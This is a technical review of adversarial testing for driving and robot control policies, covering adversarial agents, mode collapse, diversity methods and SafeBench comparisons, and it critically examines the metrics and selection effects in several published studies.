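In one game, a humanoid robot has to run past another to reach a finish line. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of its opponent. The blocking adversary trained for 20 million steps and received a reward only at the end of each game. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never learned to stand up, yet the runner failed to reach the line in 86 per cent of games.

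To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the runner lost.

| | Normal opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees the opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Runner doesn't see the opponent | 78% | 1% |

Seeing the adversary made the runner's own policy fail. A runner that couldn't see the adversary almost always won, so physical blocking doesn't explain the losses. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain them either, because a limp opponent and one that moved at random each won less than 1 per cent of games against the normal runner, although neither behaved like the opponents it had trained against. The adversary had to find particular positions that misled the runner. The activity in the runner's network supports this explanation, as it was very different from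 the activity against a normal opponent.

Gleave and colleagues also found that humanoid robots were more vulnerable than simpler four-legged ones, whose policies receive fewer numbers as input. Policies that drive from camera images might therefore be especially vulnerable. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) tested two such policies at a T-intersection in CARLA. Each receives an image of 84 by 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers. The cars they drive have to go straight across, while the adversary is supposed to turn left.

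One of the two adversaries received a reward for collisions and a smaller reward for leaving the road. The other received rewards only for driving off the road and making progress. The table shows the average error rates of the two tested cars, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 50 runs.

| | Collisions with cars | Driving off the road | Time to first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0 and 0 | 0.09 and 0.28 | none |
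| Collision-seeking adversary | 0.19 and 0.10 | 0.16 and 0.38 | 60 s and 28 s |
| Off-road adversary | 0.55 and 0.40 | 0.91 and 0.97 | 14 s and 15 s |

The adversary that didn't try to collide did more damage. In the crashes that Sharif and Marijan describe, it steers off the road, and the tested cars leave their lanes and collide with each other. Sharif and Marijan attribute this to the unusual images the adversary creates, which fits the robot results. However, they didn't test it hidden from the cameras, so the cars may also have crashed because it blocked their routes.

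The tested cars also drove badly, leaving the road even without an adversary. Their training runs averaged about 490 time steps, but the test runs had 2,000, so the cars spent much of each test in situations they had not encountered in training.

### Artefacts of the simulator and the failure check

An adversary can also exploit an error in the simulated physics. Feng and colleagues assume that a background vehicle completes a lane change in one second. To move 3.6 m sideways in that time, starting and ending with no sideways speed, a car needs a sideways acceleration of at least 4 × 3.6 / 1² = 14.4 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. In all three crashes they describe from their demonstration, a background vehicle cuts in or changes lanes, so the ego vehicle may have had less time to react than it would on a real road. Feng and colleagues say their method also works with more realistic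 movements.

Errors in the failure check can make an adversary look more successful than it is, or hide some of its success. In a sumo game between robots, one adversary knelt in the middle of the ring, and its opponent fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Gleave and colleagues counted a fall as a loss even if the robots hadn't touched, whereas under the game's original rules that is a tie. Falling over is a real weakness under either rule, but some of the adversary's wins may be due only to the rule change.

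At the T-intersection, the rates appear to measure the share of each run spent in error rather than the share of runs with a crash. Two cars that stay in contact after colliding would then raise the collision rate at every step until the run ends. Sharif and Marijan report that runs with the collision-seeking adversary stopped early after a collision, which hid later collisions with other objects. Part of the off-road adversary's apparent advantage may come from this early stopping.

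Srinivasan and colleagues judge their adversary mainly by how far the ego vehicle's reward falls. The ego vehicle receives 0.5 per step for high speed and 0.3 for staying in the right-hand lane, and loses 1 for a collision. Two steps of slow driving therefore reduce its reward by as much as the collision penalty, so an adversary could appear dangerous just by holding up traffic. They also measure run length, which is better evidence because collisions end runs early.

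### Finding the cause

Engineers can test whether a crash depends on an artefact by replaying it with one condition changed. For the lane-change crashes, they could make each lane change last three seconds, which lowers the required sideways acceleration to 1.6 m/s². If the crash no longer happens, even when the lane change starts earlier to compensate, it probably depended on the impossible manoeuvre. At the crosswalk, they could keep the pedestrian's path and set the sensor errors to zero. If the car still hits the pedestrian, the errors weren't necessary for the crash.

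Removing road users one at a time shows which ones are necessary for a crash. Wachi's contributor identification does this automatically and keeps the random numbers fixed, so chance doesn't change the result. But a vehicle can be necessary without doing anything wrong. In the crash where a car cuts in and the ego vehicle swerves into its neighbour in the next lane, removing either car prevents the collision. Wachi's method would count both as contributors, although the neighbour only stayed in its lane.

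Engineers can also leave the adversary in the scene and hide it from the tested policy, as in the robot experiment. If Wachi's ego vehicle drove safely past the rock when it couldn't detect the adversary, its avoidance rule must have caused the original crash. This test is less useful when the adversary is directly ahead, because a car that can't detect it will drive into it.

Repeating a test with a different policy can confirm why the first one crashed. On the highway, Kuutti and colleagues replaced the imitation policy with the one trained by reinforcement learning and trained new adversaries against it. At familiar speeds, the reinforcement learning policy had no collisions in 12,500 drives. This is good evidence that the imitation policy crashed because of its own weaknesses, not because the task was impossible, although the two policies didn't face exactly the same manoeuvres.

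Gleave and colleagues kept training a robot against the adversary that had beaten it. The robot learned to resist that adversary, but the researchers then trained a new one that beat it by physically getting in the way. This suggests that the extra training had fixed the original weakness but left others.

At the intersection, retraining against the off-road adversary reduced the two cars' rates of collision with other cars from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.40 to 0.07. Retraining against the collision-seeking adversary raised the rates from 0.19 to 0.26 and from 0.10 to 0.39. Sharif and Marijan explain that the cars often couldn't recover from deliberate collisions and so learned little about avoiding them.

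Some of the improvement against the off-road adversary probably came from extra training, so it doesn't prove that retraining fixed a specific weakness. Retraining added nearly half as many time steps as the original training. After it, the cars left the road less often with that adversary present (0.04 and 0.17) than they originally had without one (0.09 and 0.28). Training the same cars for the same number of additional steps without an adversary would show how much of the improvement came from the extra training.

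## Why adversaries repeat one kind of crash, and how to get variety

An adversary that has learned to cause one kind of crash tends to keep causing it, a problem known as *mode collapse*. Ten thousand crashes may then reveal only one fault. Longer training usually makes this worse, because the repetition results from the training objective itself.

### Why the best policy causes only one crash

Suppose an adversary can cause a rear-end crash worth 10 or a side collision worth 9. If it causes the rear-end crash with probability p and the side collision otherwise, its expected reward is

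10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p.

This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy never causes the side collision, even though that crash gives almost as much reward and may have a different cause. Better exploration doesn't change this, because an adversary that has found both crashes still gets more reward by causing only the higher-reward one.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, work out how training gets there. In a simplified model where the policy just picks an outcome, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

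pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ,

where the advantage A is the reward of the outcome minus the current average reward. Because of the factor p, common outcomes get larger updates. Suppose both crashes are worth 10 and a miss is worth 0, and the adversary currently causes a rear-end crash in 30 per cent of runs, a side collision in 20 per cent and a miss in the rest. The average reward is 5, so both crashes have an advantage of 5, but their updates are 1.5 and 1. The rear-end crash pulls ahead only because it was more common to begin with.

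Sinha and colleagues describe this divergence as exponential, but their formula makes it slower than that in the example with rewards of 10 and 9. The rate there is 2p(1 − p), which falls from 0.5 when the two crashes are equally common to about 0.02 when side collisions make up 1 per cent of crashes. Training may therefore end while the adversary still causes a few side collisions, and the tester has to find them among the rear-end crashes.

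Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability. The probabilities then settle in proportion to the rewards, at 10/19 and 9/19, or about 53 and 47 per cent. In a grid world with four equally good regions, the ordinary learner ended up in one and the corrected learner reached all four. They didn't test the method on driving. No two driving trajectories are exactly alike, so the tester would first have to sort crashes into types. The method also requires rewards that aren't negative, so the tester would have to convert the log probabilities used in adaptive stress testing.

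### What likelihood and entropy terms change

If every crash earns the same reward, an adversary that mixes several kinds scores as well as one that repeats a single kind. Adding a likelihood term to the reward breaks this tie in favor of repetition. Suppose the most likely rear-end crash has a probability of two in a million in ordinary traffic and the most likely side collision one in a million. Adaptive stress testing scores crashes by the natural logarithm of their probability, here −13.1 and −13.8, so the best policy repeats that exact rear-end crash. Other versions of the rear-end crash are less likely, so they also score lower.

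A common countermeasure is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the adversary for randomness. Entropy is H = −Σ π(x) log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the adversary produces run x. Entropy is largest when all runs are equally probable. If the bonus is τH, the best policy gives each run a probability proportional to exp(reward / τ). The table applies this formula to the crashes worth 10 and 9 and to 1,000 different harmless runs worth 0.

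| Weight τ | Rear-end crash | Side collision | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost none |
| 1 | 70.8% | 26.0% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 12.0% | 7.3% | 80.7% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |

Giving the bonus a small weight hardly helps, and a large weight makes the adversary mostly harmless, because there are many more ways to miss a car than to hit it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that grade reasoning steps, proves that such a bonus gives every action some probability and concludes that it prevents mode collapse. But the adversary in the top row of the table also gives every action some probability, and it produced only about one side collision in 22,000 runs.

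Programs usually add the entropy bonus at each time step, so it rewards varied actions rather than varied crashes. A pedestrian who jitters while walking into the side of the car has high entropy but still causes only one kind of crash. The bonus does prevent a more extreme form of repetition. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that without the bonus, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it may repeat one exact trajectory in a simulator without randomness.

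Adaptive stress testing has a natural choice of weight. If the reward is the exact log probability p(x) of a failing run and τ is 1, the adversary maximizes

Σ π(x) log p(x) + H(π),

which is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its own distribution and ordinary traffic. Among policies that always cause a failure, the best one produces each failure in proportion to its ordinary probability. In the example above it would cause two rear-end crashes for every side collision. With a weight of 0.1 the ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

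Several methods sample from this failure distribution without using rewards to train an adversary. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) uses Bayesian inference to sample the disturbances that lead to failure. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into trajectories, and gradually moves its output towards failures. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) calculates the distribution from the probability of failure in each state. But samples that match this distribution are only as varied as ordinary failures. If one fault causes 99 per cent of failures, 100 samples will include, on average, only one with a different cause.

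### Rewarding distance from earlier crashes

Corso and colleagues paid the solver for finding crashes unlike those it had already found. To compare two trajectories, their program divides each into n segments, replaces every segment with its average position c, and calculates

D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖.

For example, if two paths run together at first and then separate, with gaps of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3 m over five segments, D is 1.2 m. The reward for a crash is then γ times its average distance from the earlier failures on the solver's list, so a larger γ rewards novelty more. The rewards for ordinary steps and for runs without a failure stay the same.

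They tested this at the crosswalk with two cars and two pedestrians. The lead car starts 20 m from the crosswalk at 11.1 m/s, and the other car starts 17 m behind it at 12.5 m/s. The pedestrians start on opposite sides. A run counts as a failure if the lead car comes within 0.5 m of a pedestrian or the two cars come within 0.5 m of each other. Monte Carlo tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures.

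| Kind of failure | Plain reward | Reward for dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the plain reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk every time and a pedestrian then walked up to the car, which no driving policy could have prevented. With the new reward, the search found two kinds of failure that may point to real faults, but 60 per cent of its failures were still of the old kind. Corso and colleagues report only one search per reward, so chance may account for part of the difference. The list also keeps only the failures with the highest reward, so the plain search may have found other kinds and dropped them because they were less likely.

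Averaging the distances can reward a repeated crash more than a new one. Suppose the list has nine nearly identical crashes and a tenth that lies 4 m from them. If the solver repeats the tenth, the average distance is 9 × 4 / 10 = 3.6 m, while a new crash that lies 3 m from all ten scores only 3 m. Using the distance to the nearest earlier crash would fix this, since the repeat would score 0 and the new crash 3 m.

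The distance also depends on where people walked, not on why the car failed. Pedestrians who approach the stopped car from the left and from the right are several metres apart, so the solver gets a large reward for causing the same unavoidable failure from both sides. Combining the dissimilarity reward with the responsibility reward from the same paper might remove these cases, but Corso and colleagues leave that to future work.

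### Training many adversaries

Another way to get variety is to train many adversaries and let each settle on one strategy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, using the CARLA simulator. The car under test, called the ego vehicle, tries to move into the left lane, while the adversary controls the speed of the vehicle ahead of it and of two vehicles in the left lane. The ego vehicle's reward is 100 for a completed lane change, −50 for a collision and otherwise a tenth of its speed. The adversary receives the negative of that reward and also loses 50 for breaking a traffic rule.

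Chen and colleagues trained 100 adversaries against each of two tested policies. They started each adversary with different random weights and switched off exploration, the random actions that normally help a learner escape a mediocre strategy. They wanted the adversaries to get stuck on different strategies, since a strategy that isn't the best overall may still expose a weakness.

A clustering program then groups the adversaries by how often each situation occurs in their runs. It starts a new cluster whenever an adversary is further than a threshold λ from every existing cluster. The tester doesn't have to fix the number of clusters beforehand, but sets λ from a rough guess at that number, so the final count partly reflects the guess.

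Both tested policies completed more than 99 per cent of lane changes in ordinary traffic. Most of the adversaries had learned to block the rule-based policy, so it completed only 7.1 per cent against them but usually avoided a crash. The policy trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 90.6 per cent of runs against the adversaries. It sometimes drove into the vehicle ahead or one in the left lane, and sometimes stopped although it had room to move over. Chen and colleagues show examples of these patterns but don't report how many clusters they found.

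An ensemble finds unusual strategies only by luck. If one adversary in 50 learns a given strategy, an ensemble of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including it. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 10 per cent, and each adversary added requires another full training run.

### Generators with several modes

A single network can also represent several kinds of crash, but it has to learn them all. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this at an intersection in CARLA in *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*. The adversary chooses the starting position and velocity of a cyclist, who then rides at a constant speed. In their earlier work on cyclists, the adversary drew from bell curves, which have one peak each. If a cyclist can cause a crash from the left or the right of the junction but not from the middle, a single bell curve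 can fit only one side.

Their generator is a normalizing flow, which can have many peaks. It learns from scenes that a separate sampler collects, and riskier scenes count for more. The sampler moves towards scenes with a high exploration value,

c(x) = r(x) − γ p(x),

where r(x) is the risk of scene x and p(x) the generator's current probability density for it. Suppose crashes from the left have a risk of 0.9 and those from the right 0.8. With γ = 0.5, the left is more attractive at first. Once the generator's density there has risen to 0.6, its exploration value is only 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the sampler turns to the right.

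| Method | Simulator queries in training | Collision rate | Kinds of crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, one bell curve | 1,000 | 97% | one |
| Policy gradient, mixture of bell curves | 1,000 | 98% | one dominates |
| Flow, Monte Carlo sampler | 1,000 | 100% | one |
| Flow, adaptive sampler | 3,000 | 100% | several |

The mixture could have represented several kinds of crash, but training gave nearly all the weight to one of its curves. A policy gradient learns from scenes that the policy itself produces, so a curve that is rarely sampled gets little data and is sampled even less. A flexible policy therefore also needs a sampler that keeps trying other kinds of scene. The collision rate doesn't measure this variety. Ding and colleagues show it in plots of starting positions but give no score for it. When they added a model of real cyclists from German intersections, the generator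 stopped producing crashes with cyclists riding in unusual directions, so it gained realism but lost some variety.

### Asking for a particular kind of crash

A policy can also receive a goal or driving style g as an extra input, π(a | s, g), so that one network produces a cut-in on one request and sudden braking on another. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes two such methods. GOOSE trains an adversary to reach specified goals, and SEAL trains one that combines driving skills. In GOOSE, the tester must design and select the type of interaction. This guarantees variety between requests, but the adversary can still repeat one version of each type, and testers can only request crashes they have already thought of.

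### Quality-diversity search

*Quality-diversity* search keeps a large archive of different solutions instead of a single best one. The tester chooses a few measures, such as the time and angle of impact, and divides their possible values into cells. Each cell stores the most dangerous run found so far with those values. A rear-end crash with a danger score of 10 can't replace a side collision with a score of 9, because they belong in different cells. Go-Explore also keeps a pool of cells, but uses it to reach a first failure.

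Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used a well-known version, MAP-Elites, to find varied failures of robots that assist a human operator. It searched the space of scenarios better than random simulation or ordinary optimization. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *CaDRE*, applied the idea to driving. Their program takes a recorded 15-second scene, changes the steering and acceleration of one background vehicle within fixed limits, and repeats these steps:

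1. It draws a batch of changes from a bell curve over all the steering and acceleration values.
2. It simulates each one and measures the average change in steering, the time of impact and the angle of impact. If there is no collision, it uses the moment of closest approach.
3. It stores the run if its cell is empty or holds a less dangerous run.
4. It shifts the bell curve towards the changes that filled or improved a cell, favouring those that filled an empty one.
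5. When a batch brings no improvement, it restarts from a stored run, preferably one with many empty cells around it.

A run scores 1 for a collision with the ego vehicle, 0 for a collision with another vehicle, and exp(−d) for a miss by d metres. The archive has 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 cells. The table shows *coverage*, the share of cells filled, for the same number of simulated runs.

| Method | Turn across traffic | Fast lane change | U-turn |
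|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14.0% | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| GOOSE | 27.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| Policy gradient, 36 learners | 21.0% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| Same, with learners pushed apart | 21.9% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| CaDRE | 56.5% | 54.1% | 54.2% |

Pushing the 36 learners apart raised coverage by at most about two points, so repulsion between ensemble members seems to do little for this kind of variety. CaDRE has an advantage because it is the only method that searches for empty cells. Coverage also counts cells that hold only a near miss. Because a crash scores 1, the total score divided by 4,000 gives an upper limit on the share of cells with a crash. The limit is 34 to 47 per cent for CaDRE and 11 to 17 per cent for the 36 learners with repulsion, so CaDRE's lead probably holds for crashes as well.

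The method works best with few parameters. The bell curve needs a covariance for every pair of parameters, which *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) identifies as a limit on the complexity of scenarios. In a 15-second scene with ten time steps per second, changing one car's steering and acceleration at every step takes 300 parameters, which require 45,150 variances and covariances. Three cars would require about 405,000. *RCG* objects more generally that quality-diversity search and adversarial reinforcement learning both depend on handcrafted measures that don't generalize easily.

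### Variety that reveals nothing new

CaDRE's archive can fill up with crashes caused by a single fault. The tested policy brakes and steers away only if another vehicle is within 5 m and no more than 45 degrees to either side of straight ahead. It ignores a car that approaches from the side or from behind. If the archive's 20 angle bins divide the circle evenly, 15 of them lie outside the sector the policy responds to, and they contain 3,000 of the 4,000 cells. An adversary could fill many of these cells with crashes at different times and angles that all come from the same blind spot. Huang and colleagues chose measures that describe the adversary's manoeuvre and the impact, so the coverage score doesn't show how many different faults caused the crashes.

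Kim and Choi's recent method scores high for a different reason. Like Adv-BMT, it adds a colliding car to a recorded scene and works backwards from the impact. Adv-BMT places the car at random relative to the ego vehicle and always uses the same moment. Kim and Choi use a model of ordinary traffic to find a plausible position, and pick the moment when the predicted speeds nearby vary most. They measured the standard deviations of the impact point's angle around the ego vehicle and of the relative speed at impact. The last column shows how often a driving policy trained on each method's scenes collided in a set of dangerous recorded scenes.

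| Training scenes | Spread of impact point | Spread of impact speed | Collisions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | – | – | 32% |
| CAT | 80.1° | 3.14 m/s | 33% |
| SEAL | 70.8° | 3.31 m/s | 27% |
| Adv-BMT | 29.9° | 3.37 m/s | 38% |
| Kim and Choi | 86.2° | 4.75 m/s | 22% |

CAT, a method that picks collision-prone trajectories for existing cars, spread its impacts more widely than SEAL but did not improve the policy trained on its scenes. Plausibility may matter as much as variety: 62 per cent of Adv-BMT's trajectories crossed the road boundary, compared with 10 per cent of Kim and Choi's. When Kim and Choi combined their own trajectory model with Adv-BMT's random placement, the spread of impact points fell to 31.6 degrees, so most of their variety comes from where and when they place the car. The tested policy doesn't affect that placement, so the spread describes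 the generator and would be the same however many weaknesses the policy had.

Standard deviation is also a poor measure of how many kinds of crash there are. If the score is the ordinary standard deviation of the angle, a generator that hits only the middle of the left and right sides, at −90 and +90 degrees, scores 90 degrees, higher than every method in the table. The other measures have similar weaknesses.

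| Measure of variety | How it can rise without a new fault |
|---|---|
| Distance between trajectories | A pedestrian walks into a stopped car from the other side of the road |
| Number of crash types | The tester splits "side collision" into left and right |
| Number of clusters | Adversaries block the same policy at different speeds |
| Coverage of an archive | One blind spot allows impacts at many angles and times |
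| Spread of impact points | The generator alternates between two opposite sides |

The measures can also miss a new fault. Two rear-end crashes with almost identical trajectories fall into the same cell and the same cluster, even if the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead in one and braked too gently in the other.

To count faults, testers would have to group crashes by what the tested policy did wrong. One way is to repair a suspected fault and rerun every stored crash. If Huang and colleagues made their policy respond to cars in all directions, the crashes that disappeared were probably caused by the blind spot, even if they fill many cells. In Corso and colleagues' experiment, the ten failures that didn't come from a pedestrian approaching the car might need only two repairs, one to how the car brakes for pedestrians and one to its following distance. This takes more work than computing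 a score, and as with any replay, some crashes may disappear only because the car's timing has changed.

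## Comparing scenario generators on shared platforms

Collision rates from different studies are hard to compare because most groups test their own generator against their own driving policy, in scenes they chose themselves. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) put four generators and four kinds of driving policy on one platform, built on the CARLA simulator. Later studies have reused its scenes and scores.

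### How SafeBench works

SafeBench has eight types of scene, based on situations that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found to be typical of the moments before a crash:

- *Straight Obstacle*: a cyclist or pedestrian appears ahead, usually from behind something that blocks the view.
- *Turning Obstacle*: the same happens while the ego vehicle turns at an intersection.
- *Lane Changing*: the ego vehicle has to pull out around a slow car without hitting another in the next lane.
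- *Vehicle Passing*: it has to use the oncoming lane to get around an obstruction.
- *Red-light Running*: a crossing vehicle ignores a red light.
- *Unprotected Left-turn*: the ego vehicle turns left in front of an oncoming vehicle.
- *Right-turn*: it turns right with a crossing vehicle in front.
- *Crossing Negotiation*: it meets a crossing vehicle at an intersection without traffic lights.

Each type has ten routes, which differ in their surroundings, road layout and number of lanes.

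Xu and colleagues trained the tested policies in ordinary traffic with four reinforcement learning algorithms: proximal policy optimization (PPO), soft actor-critic (SAC), and two related methods, DDPG and TD3. In the basic version, a policy receives only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its forward speed, its turning speed, and a signal for a vehicle in front. Other versions add the direction of the route, a bird's-eye view or a camera image.

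Ten metrics describe how well a policy drives, and SafeBench combines them into an overall score,

overall score = Σᵢ wᵢ g(mᵢ),

where g rescales each metric mᵢ so that 1 is the best value and 0 the worst. The collision rate has a weight of 0.495. Running red lights, running stop signs and leaving the road have weights of 0.099 each. Keeping to the route, completing it and the time taken have 0.05 each, and acceleration, turning speed and crossing lane markings have 0.02 each. A run with a collision therefore loses five times as much as a run with one red-light offence. A low score means bad driving, so it counts as a success for the generator.

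### One generator that learns

Each generator produced nine or ten scenarios per route, 3,140 in total. The table shows how each generator works and its average performance across the eight types of scene.

| Generator | What it sets | Search method | Collision rate, all scenarios | Collision rate, selected scenarios | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide | starting poses | policy gradient | 48.9% | 78.9% | 60.1% |
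| AdvSim | trajectories | Bayesian optimization | 62.0% | 78.7% | 73.1% |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | parameters of rule-based scenes | grid search | 67.0% | 77.3% | 85.5% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | trajectories, within set constraints | particle swarm | 73.4% | 81.1% | 82.1% |

Bayesian optimization chooses each attempt using a statistical model of the earlier ones. A particle swarm moves a group of candidates towards the best solutions found so far. Only Learning to Collide, by Ding and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning, and it places a cyclist before the run begins. None of the four generators trains an adversary to respond to the ego vehicle step by step, so SafeBench's results don't show how well such adversaries perform.

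The shared-platform results may not show how well Learning to Collide works. Xu and colleagues adapted it to new types of scene, yet it did worst in its original one, Turning Obstacle, with a collision rate of 14 per cent, compared with 31 to 63 per cent for the other generators. The settings or the tested policy may explain the low rate just as well as the method does.

### What the selection step does to the scores

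Xu and colleagues wanted scenarios that are dangerous to more than one policy, so they ran all 3,140 scenarios against the four basic policies and kept the 2,352 in which at least two crashed. This filter also raises the generators' collision rates, and it raises the weakest generator's rate the most. Learning to Collide's rate rose by 30 percentage points and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization's by 8. The gap between the best and worst generators shrank from 24.5 points to 3.8, and CARLA Scenario Generator dropped from second place to last.

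Learning to Collide caused about 391 crashes in 800 scenarios. The filter removed 319 of these scenarios, which accounted for only about 21 of the crashes. Most of the rise in the crash rate therefore comes from discarding scenarios that did not cause a crash.

The average after selection also gives each type of scene the same weight, however few scenarios it has left. Only 13 of Learning to Collide's Turning Obstacle scenarios passed the filter, but together they count as much as its 100 Lane Changing scenarios. Weighting every selected scenario equally gives collision rates of about 77, 80, 76 and 84 per cent, in the order of the table.

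Even the crash rates before selection come from a test that favours the generators, because the researchers measured them on the same surrogate policy they used to search for scenarios, which was trained with SAC on the basic input. One of the four policies in the filter differs from this surrogate only in its random seed. The share of scenarios that passed the filter is a better measure of how the generators perform against other policies, but it counts a scenario that crashes two policies the same as one that crashes all four.

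The filter also affects the comparison of driving policies. At least two of the four basic policies crashed in every selected scenario, so their average collision rate on those scenarios should be at least 50 per cent. The reported average is 75 per cent, with 60 per cent for PPO and 83 per cent for SAC. Xu and colleagues also found that policies with a bird's-eye view crashed least and concluded that this input helps safe driving most. The view probably does help, but the filter favours this result by keeping scenarios in which policies without the view had crashed.

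### Whether a high collision rate is a good score

SafeBench counts every collision, including those from ramming. The overall score doesn't correct for this, because nearly half of its weight is on the same collisions. Against a perfect driver, a generator that produced only avoidable dangers would cause no collisions. A collision rate near 100 per cent can result from a good generator, a bad driving policy or an unfair test.

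The Vehicle Passing results suggest that crash rates often depend more on the tested policy than on the generator. All four generators caused crashes in 90 to 93 per cent of these scenarios, although they search in very different ways. The surrogate had to drive into the oncoming lane, and its only information about other vehicles was a signal for one in front. Engineers don't need an adversary to predict that a car with so little information will crash. Random traffic might have caused nearly as many crashes, but SafeBench has no random generator to compare with.

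Running several policies on the same scenarios gives some evidence of which crashes were avoidable. The basic SAC policy crashed in 82.9 per cent of the selected scenarios and PPO with a bird's-eye view in 41.6 per cent, so in at least 41 per cent of the scenarios SAC crashed and PPO did not. However, PPO took 31 seconds on average to complete a route, compared with 17 for SAC, so it may have avoided some crashes by arriving after the other vehicle had passed.

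### Generators that use language models

In *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024), a language model writes a short description of a scene, such as a car that brakes suddenly when the ego vehicle approaches. The program splits the description into behaviour, road layout and starting positions, and finds a matching piece of code for each in a library. The code is in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes that allows a range of values for quantities such as speed. After every ten simulations, the program narrows each range to within one standard deviation of the average of the values that led to crashes.

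*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, a later generator that adds a second stage. ScenGE also starts from a language model's description of one dangerous road user. It then adds ten background vehicles and alters the paths of four so that they take away the ego vehicle's room and block its view. The altered vehicles follow a script during the test. Neither method trains an adversary by reinforcement learning.

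Both studies used SafeBench's eight types of scene and averaged the results over policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD3. The collision rates in the table are comparable only within a column.

| Generator | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide | 58.4% | 40.1% |
| AdvSim | 58.6% | 41.7% |
| CARLA Scenario Generator | 67.6% | 49.3% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 62.7% | 44.0% |
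| ChatScene | 83.1% | 75.1% |
| ScenGE | – | 82.0% |

ChatScene's lead in the first column is partly due to selection. For each type of scene, the language model wrote five descriptions, and ChatScene ran each one 50 times on each of ten routes. From every 50 simulations, it kept the two crashes of the surrogate with the lowest overall score, for a total of 100 scenes out of 2,500. A generator that crashed the surrogate in only 10 per cent of simulations would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least two crashes in 50. For the older generators, SafeBench kept the nine or ten most dangerous scenes per route. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many candidates these came from, so it is unknown how much of ChatScene's lead comes from better scenes.

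The ChatScene paper also compares the generators by how useful their scenes are for training. The surrogate driving policy was trained further on each generator's scenes from eight routes, then tested on scenes from the other two. This test is fairer because the starting policy, the training length and the test scenes are the same for every generator. The collision rate fell from 55.9 per cent to 4.3 per cent after training on ChatScene's scenes, and to 13.5 per cent after training on those of the best older generator. But about a fifth of the test scenes came from ChatScene itself. All the crashes behind the 13.5 per cent could have happened in those scenes, which would mean that training on the older generator's scenes prevented crashes in all the others. Separate results for each generator's test scenes would show whether this happened.

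In the second column, the collision rates that Liu and colleagues give for the four older generators differ from those of Zhang and colleagues by the same amount for every generator in six of the eight scene types, and for three of the four in the other two. For example, all four rates are exactly 39.3 points lower for Red-light Running and exactly 6.9 points higher for Turning Obstacle. Separate simulations are very unlikely to produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues describe applying every method under consistent settings, but these rates don't look like independent measurements. They should not count as confirmation of the earlier results or as a reliable baseline for ScenGE.

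The ScenGE paper's retraining comparison repeats Zhang and colleagues' five average collision rates to the third decimal place and adds a rate of 3.1 per cent for ScenGE. The comparison is valid only if ScenGE's retrained policy faced the same test scenes. The headline claim of a 31.96 per cent improvement also needs care, because it is the difference between ScenGE and the average of the five other generators. ScenGE's lead over ChatScene alone is 6.9 points.

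Some studies use only part of SafeBench. *Traffic Scene Generation from Natural Language Description for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tests a planning method based on language models in three of the eight scenario types: Crossing Negotiation, Red-light Running and Lane Changing. It reports that the method has a higher collision rate than several trained generators, but not the highest. Such a ranking can depend on which types are chosen. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Learning to Collide ranks last among the older generators over all eight types but first over these three, with 72 per cent to CARLA Scenario Generator's 71 per cent.

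### Recorded traffic in MetaDrive

Another group of studies starts from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and uses the MetaDrive simulator to train and test driving policies. *Adv-BMT* compares its generator with three others on 500 recorded scenes, with six attempts per scene.

| Generator | Adversary hits the ego vehicle | Adversary hits other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| CAT | 47.0% | 27.1% |
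| STRIVE | 53.4% | 35.8% |
| SEAL | 58.2% | 26.1% |
| Adv-BMT | 100% | 39.1% |

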